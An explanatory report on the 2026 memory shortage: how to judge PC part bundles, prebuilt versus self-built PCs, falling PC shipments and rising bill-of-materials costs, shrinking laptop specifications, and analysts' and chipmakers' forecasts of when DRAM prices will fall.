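Intel hinted at a similar approach. Tom's Hardware reported from the Computex trade show in June that Intel said "something has to give" on memory prices and suggested it might keep selling Raptor Lake, a 2022 processor generation that supports DDR4. That would give builders more choice, but the 14% average loss with DDR4 applies to processors of this kind.

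### How to tell whether a bundle saves money

Some shops charge less for memory when it is bundled with other parts. In mid-October, Newegg bundles of memory, a motherboard, a processor and sometimes an SSD could save a buyer up to $358, according to Tom's Hardware. Some bundles bring memory down to its pre-shortage price or lower, according to the site's build guide. These offers sell out quickly.

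The advertised saving can be misleading, because a shop may count discounts that the buyer could get without the bundle. In late November, for example, Tom's Hardware's *We built the best all-around DIY PC we could from Cyber Monday* (2026) listed these parts, all on sale separately:

| Part | Price before discount | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus processor | $309.95 | $232 |
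| Asus ROG Strix Z890-E motherboard | $399 | $239 |
| Klevv 32GB DDR5-6000 kit | $477.99 | $447.99 |
| **Total** | **$1,186.94** | **$918.99** |

Suppose a shop had offered the three parts together for $829 and advertised a saving of $358. That figure would be correct measured against the first column, but a buyer could have ordered the same parts separately for $919, so the bundle would have saved only $90. The other $268 would have come from discounts available to everyone.

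A simple way to check is to work out what the memory costs within the bundle:

memory price = bundle price − the lowest separate prices of the other parts

The memory in this imaginary bundle effectively costs $829 − $232 − $239 = $358. The buyer can compare this with the price of the cheapest suitable kit on sale that day, here $448. The bundle is therefore a good deal for someone who wants all three parts.

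The bundle is a poor deal for someone who would have been happy with a simpler motherboard. That buyer should value the bundled board only at what a cheaper substitute would have cost. Tom's Hardware's cheapest build uses a $139 board that takes the same family of processors. Counting the bundled board at $139 instead of $239 brings the cost of the memory to $458, which is $10 more than the kit by itself.

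Free gifts work the same way. In February, Newegg included a liquid cooler with the Ryzen 5 9600X processor in Clayton's build, while Amazon sold the processor for less without one. The cooler was worth only what the buyer would otherwise have spent on cooling.

### A finished PC, used memory or waiting

A finished PC can cost less than its parts. PC Gamer's *Prices are going up all over* (2026) gave two reasons in January: large PC builders pay less for memory and graphics cards than individuals do, and shops are often selling machines they bought before the latest price increases. Warwick still found in October that price rises were reaching finished PCs more slowly. Meikleham's *The reason why prebuilt PCs might be a better buy in 2026* (2026) gave similar advice in September.

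The size of the advantage depends on what the comparison includes. In March, SlashGear's *Is Building Your Own PC Still The Cheaper Option In 2026?* (2026) compared a finished gaming PC at just under $1,400 with similar parts at $1,478. The parts total included $139 for Windows, which many builders get for less or already own. Without Windows, building would have been about $60 cheaper. But SlashGear allowed only $150 for the motherboard, case and power supply together, and those three cost $259 in Tom's Hardware's cheapest build. Using $259 instead raises the parts total to about $1,590, or $1,450 without Windows, so the finished PC is cheaper either way.

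Buyers of prebuilt PCs should check how the manufacturer kept the price down. Tom's Hardware has found dozens with a single memory module, and one of PC Gamer's January recommendations paired a current graphics card with DDR4. Such a machine can still be good value, but it isn't equivalent to the example build.

There is no good figure for the typical saving on used memory because the main price trackers follow new kits. Sellers can see the price of new kits and have little reason to charge what they paid in 2025. A buyer should check that the modules are for desktops, since laptop and server modules do not fit, and run a memory test while the modules can still be returned. The manufacturer's warranty may cover only the first owner.

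Waiting has cost money so far. The lowest price of a DDR5-6000 kit rose by $75 between early June and mid-October, and a builder who delayed buying an RX 9070 XT from July to late November paid about $310 more. Whether waiting longer will save money depends on prices in 2027 and beyond, which can only be forecast. Delaying only some of the parts is less risky. TechSpot's *PC Buying Guide* points out that the overpriced parts are also the easiest to add later, and suggests starting with less memory and storage and reusing old drives until prices come down.

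### Are builders putting off upgrades?

There are signs that many builders are changing their plans because of DDR5 prices, but no good measurement of how many. Rißka writes that the prices are deterring DDR4 owners from moving to a new platform, and AMD's decision to revive a processor from 2022 suggests that the company sees demand from the same people. AMD has also told Tom's Hardware that builders are considering single modules. One reader who commented on the site's June report had bought 32GB of DDR4 a year earlier, planning to switch to AM5 in early 2027, and now intends to skip that platform.

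ComputerBase's weekly poll of 11 October 2026 asked readers how much memory they had in their gaming PCs, when they had last bought some, and whether they had hurried to buy more as prices rose. Vecellio del Monego's article opened the voting, so it contains no results.

The results of such a poll may be skewed because readers choose whether to answer. People who have just paid €500 for a kit, or have given up on buying one, may be more likely to respond than those who bought plenty of memory in 2024. Readers of a hardware site also upgrade more often than most PC owners. A large number of votes would not correct for either problem. ComputerBase ran a similar poll about a year earlier, near the start of the price rise. Comparing the two polls would be more informative than looking at either alone, if similar readers answered both.

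## What has the shortage meant for people who buy finished computers and other devices?

The average price of a new PC rose about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and some cheap laptops now come with less memory or storage. PC makers shipped about a fifth fewer machines in the third quarter than a year earlier, largely because shops and customers had stocked up before prices rose. Prices of finished computers rose later and far less than those of memory sold separately, but they were still climbing at the end of the year.

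### How far did PC shipments fall?

The research firm IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier (*PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026). Another firm, Omdia (2026), counted 58.1 million, down 21.2%. A third, Counterpoint, put the total at 57 million, down 21%, according to Engadget's *PC shipments are in the toilet* (2026).

Omdia counts shipments as "sell-in", the machines that makers deliver to distributors and shops, so its total includes unsold laptops in a distributor's warehouse.

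The breakdown by maker explains the gap of 4.6 million between IDC's and Omdia's figures. Both firms count desktops, laptops and workstations, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in product types. The IDC figures are from DonanımHaber's *En çok satan bilgisayar markaları açıklandı* (2026), except for the 14% fall among smaller makers, which is from Lilly's *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come* (2026).

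| Maker | IDC, millions | Change in a year | Omdia, millions | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 14.9 | −22.6% | 14.9 | −22.9% |
| HP | 10.3 | −30.9% | 10.3 | −31.0% |
| Dell | 7.6 | −25.0% | 7.6 | −25.0% |
| Apple | 5.9 | −11.3% | 6.8 | −11.3% |
| Asus | 5.5 | −8.6% | 5.4 | −6.6% |
| Others | 18.4 | −14% | 13.1 | −17.6% |
| **Total** | **62.7** | **−20.1%** | **58.1** | **−21.2%** |

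IDC and Omdia report almost the same PC counts for Lenovo, HP and Dell. IDC counts 5.3 million more PCs from small makers, and Omdia counts 0.9 million more from Apple, which no longer publishes unit sales.

Small makers are also the group whose figures IDC has revised most. In October 2025, IDC (2025) estimated that 75.9 million PCs had shipped in the third quarter of that year, 18.6 million of them from small makers. It now puts the total at 78.5 million, and the 14% fall to 18.4 million in 2026 implies that small makers shipped about 21.4 million in the 2025 quarter. The 2026 count is also preliminary. If IDC raises the small makers' count by the same proportion, their fall will shrink to about 1%.

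The three largest makers shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs than a year earlier, according to Warwick's October report on the $449.97 kit and, before it, Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026). Omdia's numbers confirm the total, with Lenovo down 4.4 million, HP 4.7 million and Dell 2.5 million. These companies made 60% of all PCs a year earlier but account for 74% of the decline. IDC explains that the stocking-up earlier in the year affected them most, according to IT之家's *IDC：尽管 PC 市场困境持续，但相应产品价格仍将维持高位且远高于去年同期水平* (2026).

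### How much of the fall is due to high prices?

Warwick linked the fall to the higher cost of parts. IDC attributes it more to timing. PC makers and shops bought heavily in the first half of 2026 to get ahead of price rises, then spent the summer selling that stock. The third quarter is normally higher than the second because of the new school year, but this time it was 9.1% lower.

The earlier quarters fit that account. IDC found that shipments rose 3% in the first quarter, largely because consumers and businesses bought early. Shipments fell only 3.8% in the second quarter, less than the 4.9% that *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) first estimated.

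The nine-month total removes most of this effect, since it counts a PC whether it ships in May or August. Over the first three quarters of 2026, shipments fell 7% and the average price rose about 20%, according to the IDC figures in 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). If third-quarter shipments had also fallen 7%, they would have dropped by 5.5 million PCs instead of 15.8 million. By this estimate, timing explains about two-thirds of the third-quarter fall, and weaker demand and supply explain the rest.

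A third is probably too low, because PCs were more expensive in the third quarter than earlier in the year. Spending on PCs rose 2.2% in that quarter while the number of machines fell by a fifth, according to IDC figures reported by 聯合新聞網. The average price must have been about 28% higher than a year earlier (1.022 divided by 0.799). Buyers probably cut back more in response to that increase than to the smaller one in the spring.

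Some of the decline has nothing to do with memory. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and many people replaced old computers just before the deadline. Omdia (2025) called this the dominant factor in that quarter's growth. Shipments in 2026 are therefore being compared with an unusually good quarter, and they would probably have fallen even at the old prices. IDC also mentions a weaker economy and shortages of parts, but distributors had too much stock, which suggests that a lack of finished PCs was not the main constraint.

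Omdia predicts that PC shipments will fall 24% in the fourth quarter from a year earlier, and Counterpoint predicts a fall of around 27%. IDC's forecast of 255 million PCs for the whole year leaves only about 58 million for the last three months. PC makers were already stocking up in late 2025 (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026, *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*), so the comparison is with a strong quarter. Even so, two such quarters in a row would be hard to explain by early buying alone, because shipments should then recover once shops have sold their stock.

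So high prices had kept fewer people from buying by September than the 20% fall suggests. But the shortage still indirectly caused most of the fall, because the early buyers were trying to avoid the price rises it brought.

### A $699 PC with $699 of parts

The shortage has sharply raised the cost of the parts in an ordinary computer, according to Omdia figures reported by マイナビニュース (2026). A standard PC that sold for $699 in the first quarter of 2025 contained parts worth $435. The same parts cost $665 in the second quarter of 2026 and $699 in the third. This total, known as the bill of materials, excludes assembly, shipping and profit, so a company still selling the PC for $699 would have nothing left to cover them.

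Omdia gives each part's share of the total as a rounded percentage, from which the amounts in dollars follow:

| Part | First quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $22 (5%) | $140 (20%) | $118 |
| Storage | $48 (11%) | $154 (22%) | $106 |
| Processor | $131 (30%) | $147 (21%) | $16 |
| Everything else | $234 (54%) | $258 (37%) | $24 |
| **Total** | **$435** | **$699** | **$264** |

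Memory and storage together rose from $70 to $294, accounting for $224 (85%) of the $264 increase. Memory went up more than sixfold and storage a little over threefold. The processor became slightly more expensive, but its share fell from 30% to 21%.

In February 2026, HP disclosed that memory made up 35% of its bill of materials, up from between 15% and 18% a quarter earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* (2026). That is far above the 20% in Omdia's example, perhaps because HP includes storage in its figure or sells more machines with a lot of memory.

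In early 2025, the $699 PC sold for $264 more than its parts cost, which covered assembly, transport and the profits of the maker and the shop. It would now have to sell for $963, or 38% more, to keep that sum the same, and for $1,123, or 61% more, to keep the same percentage margin.

Actual increases were smaller than that. In July 2026 comparable PCs cost 20% to 40% more than a year earlier, according to Omdia figures in Cyprus Mail's *global pc market hit by rising costs and delayed demand* (2026). At those rates, a $699 machine would cost $839 to $979. Most of that range is below $963, which is consistent with what Omdia analyst Ben Yeh said in October, that PC makers had raised prices several times without fully covering their costs. Those uncovered costs give PC makers a reason to raise prices again even if memory stops getting more expensive.

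### Higher prices for smaller laptops

PC makers can raise the price of a model, put less in it, or stop selling it. They have done all of these.

Dell's XPS 13 shows the first two at once. In June 2026 Dell launched the laptop at $699 with 8GB of memory and 512GB of storage, and said a 256GB version would follow. HotHardware's *PC Market Braces For Pricing Volatility As Memory Shortage Extends To 2027* (2026) expected the smaller version to cost $599. Instead, TechRadar reported in the autumn, Dell priced it at $699, the same starting price as before for half the storage, and raised the 512GB model to $799. A version with 16GB of memory and 512GB of storage also went up by $100, to $999.

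At those prices, going from 8GB to 16GB of memory costs $200, or $25 per gigabyte. The cheapest DDR5-6000 desktop kit on 14 October cost about $14 per gigabyte. The two aren't the same product, and laptop makers charged heavily for extra memory long before the shortage. But a buyer who needs 16GB has little choice, because most thin laptops have their memory soldered to the main board and the owner can't add more later.

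The shortage has affected cheap machines most. The parts in short supply make up more of their price, and their buyers are more likely to give up on buying when the price rises. In March Omdia forecast that shipments of PCs under $500 would fall 28% in 2026, to about 62 million, while those at $900 and above would grow slightly, according to FutureFive's *PC shipments to plunge in 2026 on memory shortages* (2026). Yeh said the cheapest models also often use older, low-capacity chips that some suppliers have stopped making. A PC maker that can't get enough memory also earns more by putting what it has into expensive machines.

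Apple's MacBook Neo, the least expensive MacBook so far, sold well with 8GB of memory, and IDC (2026) found that competition from it was keeping some cheap laptops on the market. But it also made 8GB acceptable again. Windows Central (2026) lists the XPS 13, HP's OmniBook 5 and Acer's Swift Air 14 among the 8GB Windows laptops it tested during the year.

#### What 8GB and 4GB are good for

Windows Central reviewer Cale Hunt found that Windows 11 ran surprisingly well on a PC with 8GB of memory. He considers that amount reasonable for office work, email, streaming, homework and light gaming. It is a poor choice for editing large videos, keeping many heavy programs open at once, or playing demanding games, some of which already run short of memory on a 16GB desktop.

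HP's OmniBook 3, on sale around Black Friday, has even less memory, with 4GB, Microsoft's minimum for Windows 11. That is enough to start the system and do one or two simple tasks. But Windows and its background programs use much of it, so a browser with several open tabs can fill the rest and slow the computer down. Hunt couldn't think of any situation in which he would be happy with 4GB, and his colleagues agreed. He expects more such laptops as makers try to refill the cheap end of the market, though this is a guess that isn't based on their plans.

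Comparing prices with last year's can mislead shoppers who don't check the specifications first. A laptop that still costs $699 may have a lower specification than it did last year, which is effectively a price increase.

### IDC's forecast for the average PC

On 2 December IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 34.8% more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the average consumer PC 27.8% more, according to Windows Central's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026). IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026) reports that IDC expects the average PC price to rise a further 15.7% in 2027, to $1,331. IDC predicts that the average will fall to $1,300 in 2028.

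The 34.8% figure covers only one quarter. IDC's 2027 figures imply an average PC price of about $1,150 for 2026. Combining the 20% rise in the first three quarters with the forecast for the fourth gives an increase of roughly 23% for the year, which puts the 2025 average at around $930. A typical PC in 2027 would cost about 40% more than one in 2025. In June, IDC had expected prices to rise only 17% in 2026.

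These averages can rise even when no computer's price changes. If a shop sells one laptop at $400 and one at $1,000, the average is $700. If it stops stocking the cheaper one, the average becomes $1,000. Since cheap PCs are disappearing fastest, part of IDC's increase must come from this effect. Omdia's estimate of 20% to 40% compares similar machines, so it is a better guide for someone replacing an old PC with an equivalent one.

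### Phones, consoles, graphics cards and SSDs

Phones contain both DRAM and flash storage, and cheap phones are in the same position as cheap laptops. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and the average price to rise 28.7%, to $586, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). For 2027, IDC forecasts an average price of $682 and assumes that every major brand will raise prices by 10% to 30%. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) warns shoppers about these increases.

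The average price of a phone is forecast to rise partly because fewer low-priced phones will be sold. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. If these phones cost $130 on average and the average price of all other phones stayed at its 2025 level, the overall average would still rise from about $455 to about $580, which is more than half of the forecast increase. Some phones will leave the under-$200 group only because their price rises from $190 to $210, but many buyers who used to spend $150 will have to spend more or keep the phone they have.

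Games consoles also use DRAM and an SSD, but their makers have fewer ways to economise. Developers write each game for a fixed amount of memory, so a company can't sell a version of the same console with half the memory. It can reduce the storage, charge more, or accept a smaller profit and hope to earn the money back on games.

Graphics cards have become more expensive for PC builders. The price of AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT rose 45% between July and late November. Omdia lists graphics cards among the parts that PC makers had trouble getting in the third quarter, so the shortage affects finished gaming PCs too.

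The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026) reports that a 1TB Crucial SSD rose from $100 to $392 on Amazon's US site. All 18 memory and storage products the newspaper checked had gone up, by between 85% and 553%. The Crucial drive is not typical, however. Tom's Hardware found a 1TB SSD for $150 in late November, and Micron has stopped supplying Crucial products to shops, so $392 may be what a seller asks for one of the last in stock. Availability also varies, and on 1 October Sharaf DG, an electronics chain in the United Arab Emirates, had none of the internal SSDs The National was tracking.

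### Why finished goods react later than loose memory

The price of a memory kit more than doubled within weeks in the autumn of 2025. PC makers began to raise prices only towards the end of that year, and the average PC was still getting more expensive a year later.

Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to make and sell a computer. A PC maker agrees on memory prices with its suppliers each quarter and keeps some chips in stock. It then builds the machine and ships it to a distributor, which may hold it for months. In the autumn, shops were still selling laptops they had bought early in 2026, which contained memory from before the latest price increases.

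Sellers can raise the price of old stock, as those with leftover Crucial kits have done. This is easier for a shop selling memory kits than for a PC maker, because the shop can change its prices every day and its buyers have few alternatives when every other kit has gone up too. PC makers publish list prices for whole product lines, and their largest customers often negotiate prices in advance. PC makers also compete with companies that may have more cheap memory in reserve. Dell kept its $699 starting price and cut the storage, which suggests that it was worried about losing buyers if it charged more.

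In Omdia's example, memory made up only 5% of the cost of parts in early 2025. If the price of memory rises fivefold and nothing else changes, the total cost of parts rises by 20%. The increase affects the cost of a memory kit much more because the kit has almost no other parts.

By October the increases had fully reached the prices customers pay, according to Omdia's research director, Ishan Dutt. His colleague Yeh said PC makers had not yet recovered their costs, which suggests that prices would rise further. IDC expects shops with too much stock to run promotions, so buyers may still find short-lived bargains. Windows Central's *HP, Lenovo, and Dell took the biggest hit* (2026) presents such bargains as less likely, because those shops had paid high prices for their stock and would not want to sell it at a loss. But in late November, Dell offered an XPS 13 for $499 in its Black Friday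 sale, $200 below the laptop's normal starting price.

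## When do analysts and manufacturers expect prices to fall?

Most analysts expect contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise more slowly through 2027 and to fall in 2028. Manufacturers expect memory to stay scarce until at least 2028, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Even if the contract price halves in 2028, the price of a $450 kit may fall by only about a third.

The table lists the main forecasts made since September 2026.

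| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Prediction | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acer, PC maker | September | PC prices fall from the second half of 2027 | Buys memory |
| Micron, chipmaker | Late September, repeated in early December | Memory scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Sells memory |
| SK hynix, chipmaker | 28 October | Demand exceeds supply until 2030 | Sells memory |
| Team Group, module maker | 2 November | Tightest supply lasts until mid-2027 | Sells kits and holds stock |
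| Counterpoint, research firm | By 18 November | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells research |
| TrendForce, research firm | 27 November | Contract prices fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 if demand is weaker | Sells research |
| GF Securities, brokerage | Around the end of November | Contract price halves in 2028 | Advises investors |

### What the analysts predict

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, those increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier.

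Nine days later TrendForce added two scenarios, described in UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In the base case, price rises shrink each quarter and may stop in the second half of 2027. Contract prices then fall across all product types from the first quarter of 2028. In the "bear case", which is bad for chipmakers but good for shoppers, server makers cut their orders and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks instead of buying. Prices then start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

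According to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*, Jeff Pu of GF Securities forecasts in his base case that the contract price will peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028. The fall would be 25% if demand holds up better than he expects, and 75% in his most extreme case. TrendForce did not say how far prices would fall. Pu also lowered his forecast for 2027. He had expected quarterly rises of 10%, 7%, 5% and 3%, which compound to 27% over the year. He now expects rises of 6% and 3%, then no change, for a total of 9%.

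Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said in October that SK hynix's quarterly profit had not peaked and that the upward trend would probably last at least through 2027, UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* reports. This sounds more bullish than the firm's price forecast, but the two are compatible because a chipmaker's profit can keep growing after DDR5 prices level off if it sells more memory or charges more for HBM.

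### What the companies predict

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in September that the company could not see when supply and demand would balance. Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* quotes him as speaking of calendar 2027 and 2028, but *Trendforce*, from the Swiss online shop Digitec, gives them as fiscal years. He was more optimistic in June, when he expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, Jacobs reported in *Micron CEO expects memory shortages to stretch beyond 2027*.

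SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. That includes memory customers are still negotiating to buy. Signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, according to 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

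Gerry Chen, the head of Team Group, expects contract prices to rise through the first quarter of 2027, and thinks prices in the second half of that year will depend on whether new factories open on time. He also gave the starkest warning, that buyers might soon be unable to get memory even if they have the money, but Hardwareluxx notes that he did not predict that consumer RAM would disappear.

Acer's chairman and chief executive, Jason Chen, disagrees with nearly all of this. In September he told reporters that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5 (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). He expected PC prices to rise another 5% to 20% by the end of 2026, level off in the first half of 2027 and then fall as Chinese manufacturers added capacity. He also accused the big memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins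 (Tom's Hardware, *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*).

All of these companies gain if others believe their forecasts. A customer who expects years of scarcity will sign a longer contract at a higher price, while Acer can bargain harder if its suppliers fear a glut.

### Where the forecasts really conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different products. TrendForce's scenarios cover contract prices for ordinary DRAM, while the chipmakers, as Digitec points out, are talking about all memory, including HBM. HBM could remain scarce after DDR5 becomes easier to buy. The bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, when TrendForce and GF Securities expect ordinary DRAM prices to level off.

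A shortage can also continue after prices stop rising. If PC makers cannot pay more, the price may stay flat while some of them still get less memory than they want. TrendForce itself expects demand for DRAM to exceed supply in 2027, so most of the forecasts for that year are compatible.

TrendForce and Micron disagree about 2028. In TrendForce's base case, supply loosens and contract prices fall for every type of ordinary DRAM, while Micron expects an even tighter market than in 2026. Digitec suggests that timing explains part of the gap, because the chipmakers spoke before the signs of weaker orders were clear. But Micron's Mehrotra repeated his forecast in early December, after TrendForce had published its scenarios, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*.

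The heads of Acer and Team Group also disagree about how easy it is to buy memory now. Each may be describing his own company's position. Acer is a large PC maker, and TechRadar's *Is the RAM crisis overblown?* suggests its chief was talking mainly about the Chinese market. Chipmakers supply bigger customers before module makers such as Team Group, and in September Team Group's Gerry Chen expected the imbalance to get worse as chipmakers signed more long-term agreements, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026).

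Chipmakers know their order books better than any analyst, but those orders show what customers want today, and customers may change their plans before 2028. DRAM prices collapsed within months in 2022, after the pandemic boom. TrendForce's base case also depends on a slowdown in server shipment growth in 2028, which nobody can observe yet.

### New factories and Chinese chips

New factories will add little supply before 2028. Several chipmakers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but they first have to finish the buildings, install equipment and prepare materials. TrendForce therefore expects production to increase meaningfully only in the second half of 2027, with large amounts of memory following in 2028 because the chips take time to make (*Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight*, 2026). Micron plans to start two sites in mid-2027 and two more in mid-2028,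 and each will increase output gradually.

Micron expects supply to grow by a little over 20% in both years, so whether prices fall depends on whether demand grows more slowly than that. In July TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply in 2026 was only 1% to 2% below demand. If supply grew 23% in 2027, demand growth of less than about 21% would close the gap. TrendForce expected demand to grow faster and the gap to widen, but the gap could narrow instead if orders were modestly lower than expected.

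Chipmakers can also slow their expansion. Micron is spending more of its budget on buildings, which it can fill with equipment later if customers want the memory. Zuhair's *Memory Suppliers Are Actually Worried the Demand Boom Won’t Last ‘Too Long’* relays a report that Samsung and SK hynix have planned cautiously because they see a risk of oversupply by 2028. That fear is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's public forecast of a shortage until 2030.

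HBM could also slow a fall in DDR5 prices. TrendForce estimates that HBM4, the newest type, will sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Each gigabyte of HBM displaces two and a half gigabytes of other DRAM. At Pu's peak of $16 per gigabyte, that DRAM would sell for $40, so switching to HBM would bring in more revenue only near the top of TrendForce's range. At $8 per gigabyte, it would sell for $20, and HBM would bring in more at any price in the range. Chipmakers with enough HBM customers could then make less DDR5, which would support its price.

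Chinese manufacturers are harder for the three big companies to predict. Acer, HP and Asus already use chips from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in some products. Memory makers' shares fell sharply in October after CXMT announced 4F², a new design that packs memory cells closer together. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that Micron's president dismissed the design as having no practical benefit. Outlook Respawn reported that Kyung-Hyeon Kye, a former head of Samsung's chip business, expected in May that Chinese expansion could bring a surge in memory supply in late 2027 or early 2028. His dates match TrendForce's two scenarios, but neither he nor Acer's chief gave a figure for the effect on prices.

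### Data-centre spending, export rules and weak consumer demand

When prices fall depends mostly on AI spending. In August, TrendForce predicted that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise another 50% in 2027, and that the share spent on DRAM and flash storage chips would increase from 47% to 68%.

Those percentages are difficult to sustain. For every $100 cloud companies spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else. Their memory bill would more than double, while their budget for processors, buildings and power would shrink by 9%. Some cloud companies were already spending more cash than they brought in during 2026. They may find the money, but this is why TrendForce treats their willingness to pay as a key uncertainty.

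Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders for server memory outside long-term agreements in the fourth quarter. This partly eased the pressure on supply, but American companies bought most of the memory they gave up. People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered about six million Nvidia chips and expected to receive only about 1% of them over four months. Without the chips, these companies have less use for the memory that goes with them.

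New US export rules could reduce such orders further by limiting access to advanced AI chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. TrendForce also mentions electricity shortages, a possible turn against data centres after the US midterm elections, and the chance that Nvidia will lend less to "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing. A Samsung executive played down the risk from neoclouds, saying they made up only about 8% of the market.

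Shoppers and PC makers have less influence, but they are resisting high prices. In November TrendForce (2026) reported that some PC makers with growing stocks of unsold machines were changing their plans to buy memory in 2027. Traders were also struggling to find buyers. On 27 November the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell 0.7% to $60.33. This is weak evidence that prices are starting to fall, since the chip still cost well above the roughly $47 that Hardwareluxx reported early that month.

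### When would shoppers notice?

Lower contract prices take months to reach shops because module makers must first use up the chips they bought at the old price, then build and ship new kits, and shops must sell their existing stock. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* forecasts a delay of at least several months. If the delay is three to six months, cheaper kits would arrive around mid-2028 in TrendForce's base case and in early or mid-2028 in its weaker-demand case. Jakobi therefore expects memory to remain expensive throughout 2027.

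Shop prices can also fall before contract prices do, as some did in spring 2026. A similar dip in 2027 would not necessarily mean the shortage was over.

#### What a halved contract price could do to a $450 kit

Pu's figures allow a rough calculation of what a 32GB kit might cost once the lower contract price has reached shops. It assumes that:

- the module maker pays the full contract price for the chips;
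- circuit boards, other parts and assembly cost $10, which is a guess;
- the module maker earns a gross margin of 13.28%, as Team Group did in the third quarter of 2025, and sells directly to the shopper.

In the base case, the chips cost 32 × $8 = $256. Adding $10 and dividing by 0.8672, the share of the price that covers costs, gives a price of about $307.

| Fall from $16 per gigabyte | Contract price | Chips for 32GB | Price of the kit | Compared with $450 |
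|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12 | $384 | $454 | +1% |
| 50% (base case) | $8 | $256 | $307 | −32% |
| 75% | $4 | $128 | $159 | −65% |

The kit's price would fall by less than the contract price because, at $450, the kit already sells for less than the cost of new chips, which is $512 for 32GB at $16 per gigabyte. A 25% fall in the contract price would only bring the cost of new chips back into line with the kit's current price. Even after a 75% fall, the kit would cost well over the $90 it cost in July 2025.

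The result depends heavily on the starting price, and also on the module maker's margin. The June contract price of $41 for a 2GB chip is $20.50 per gigabyte, so Pu's $16 may be an average that includes cheaper kinds of DRAM. Halving the June price would put the kit at about $390. A module maker that kept the 49% margin Team Group earned in the third quarter of 2026 would charge about $524 in the base case, though competition would make that difficult when prices were falling. A maker with too much expensive stock might have to sell at a loss.

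### How did an earlier forecast do?

In October 2025 TrendForce predicted that DDR5 contract prices would rise throughout 2026, especially in the first half. Prices did rise, and most of the year's increase came in the first half.

Yet only seven weeks before that forecast, TrendForce had expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted a smaller decline than before because AI was increasing demand. Cloud companies then ordered far more memory than expected.

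Forecasters also underestimated the size of the rise. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) found that prices in the first quarter of 2026 had passed even its most extreme scenario. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its estimate of 2026 memory sales from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. TrendForce's November figures imply sales of about $1 trillion.

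These errors show that a change in cloud companies' orders can quickly make a forecast wrong, though they don't mean that the forecasts for 2028 are also too low. TrendForce's base case extends more than a year ahead, further than the 2025 forecast that was wrong about the direction.
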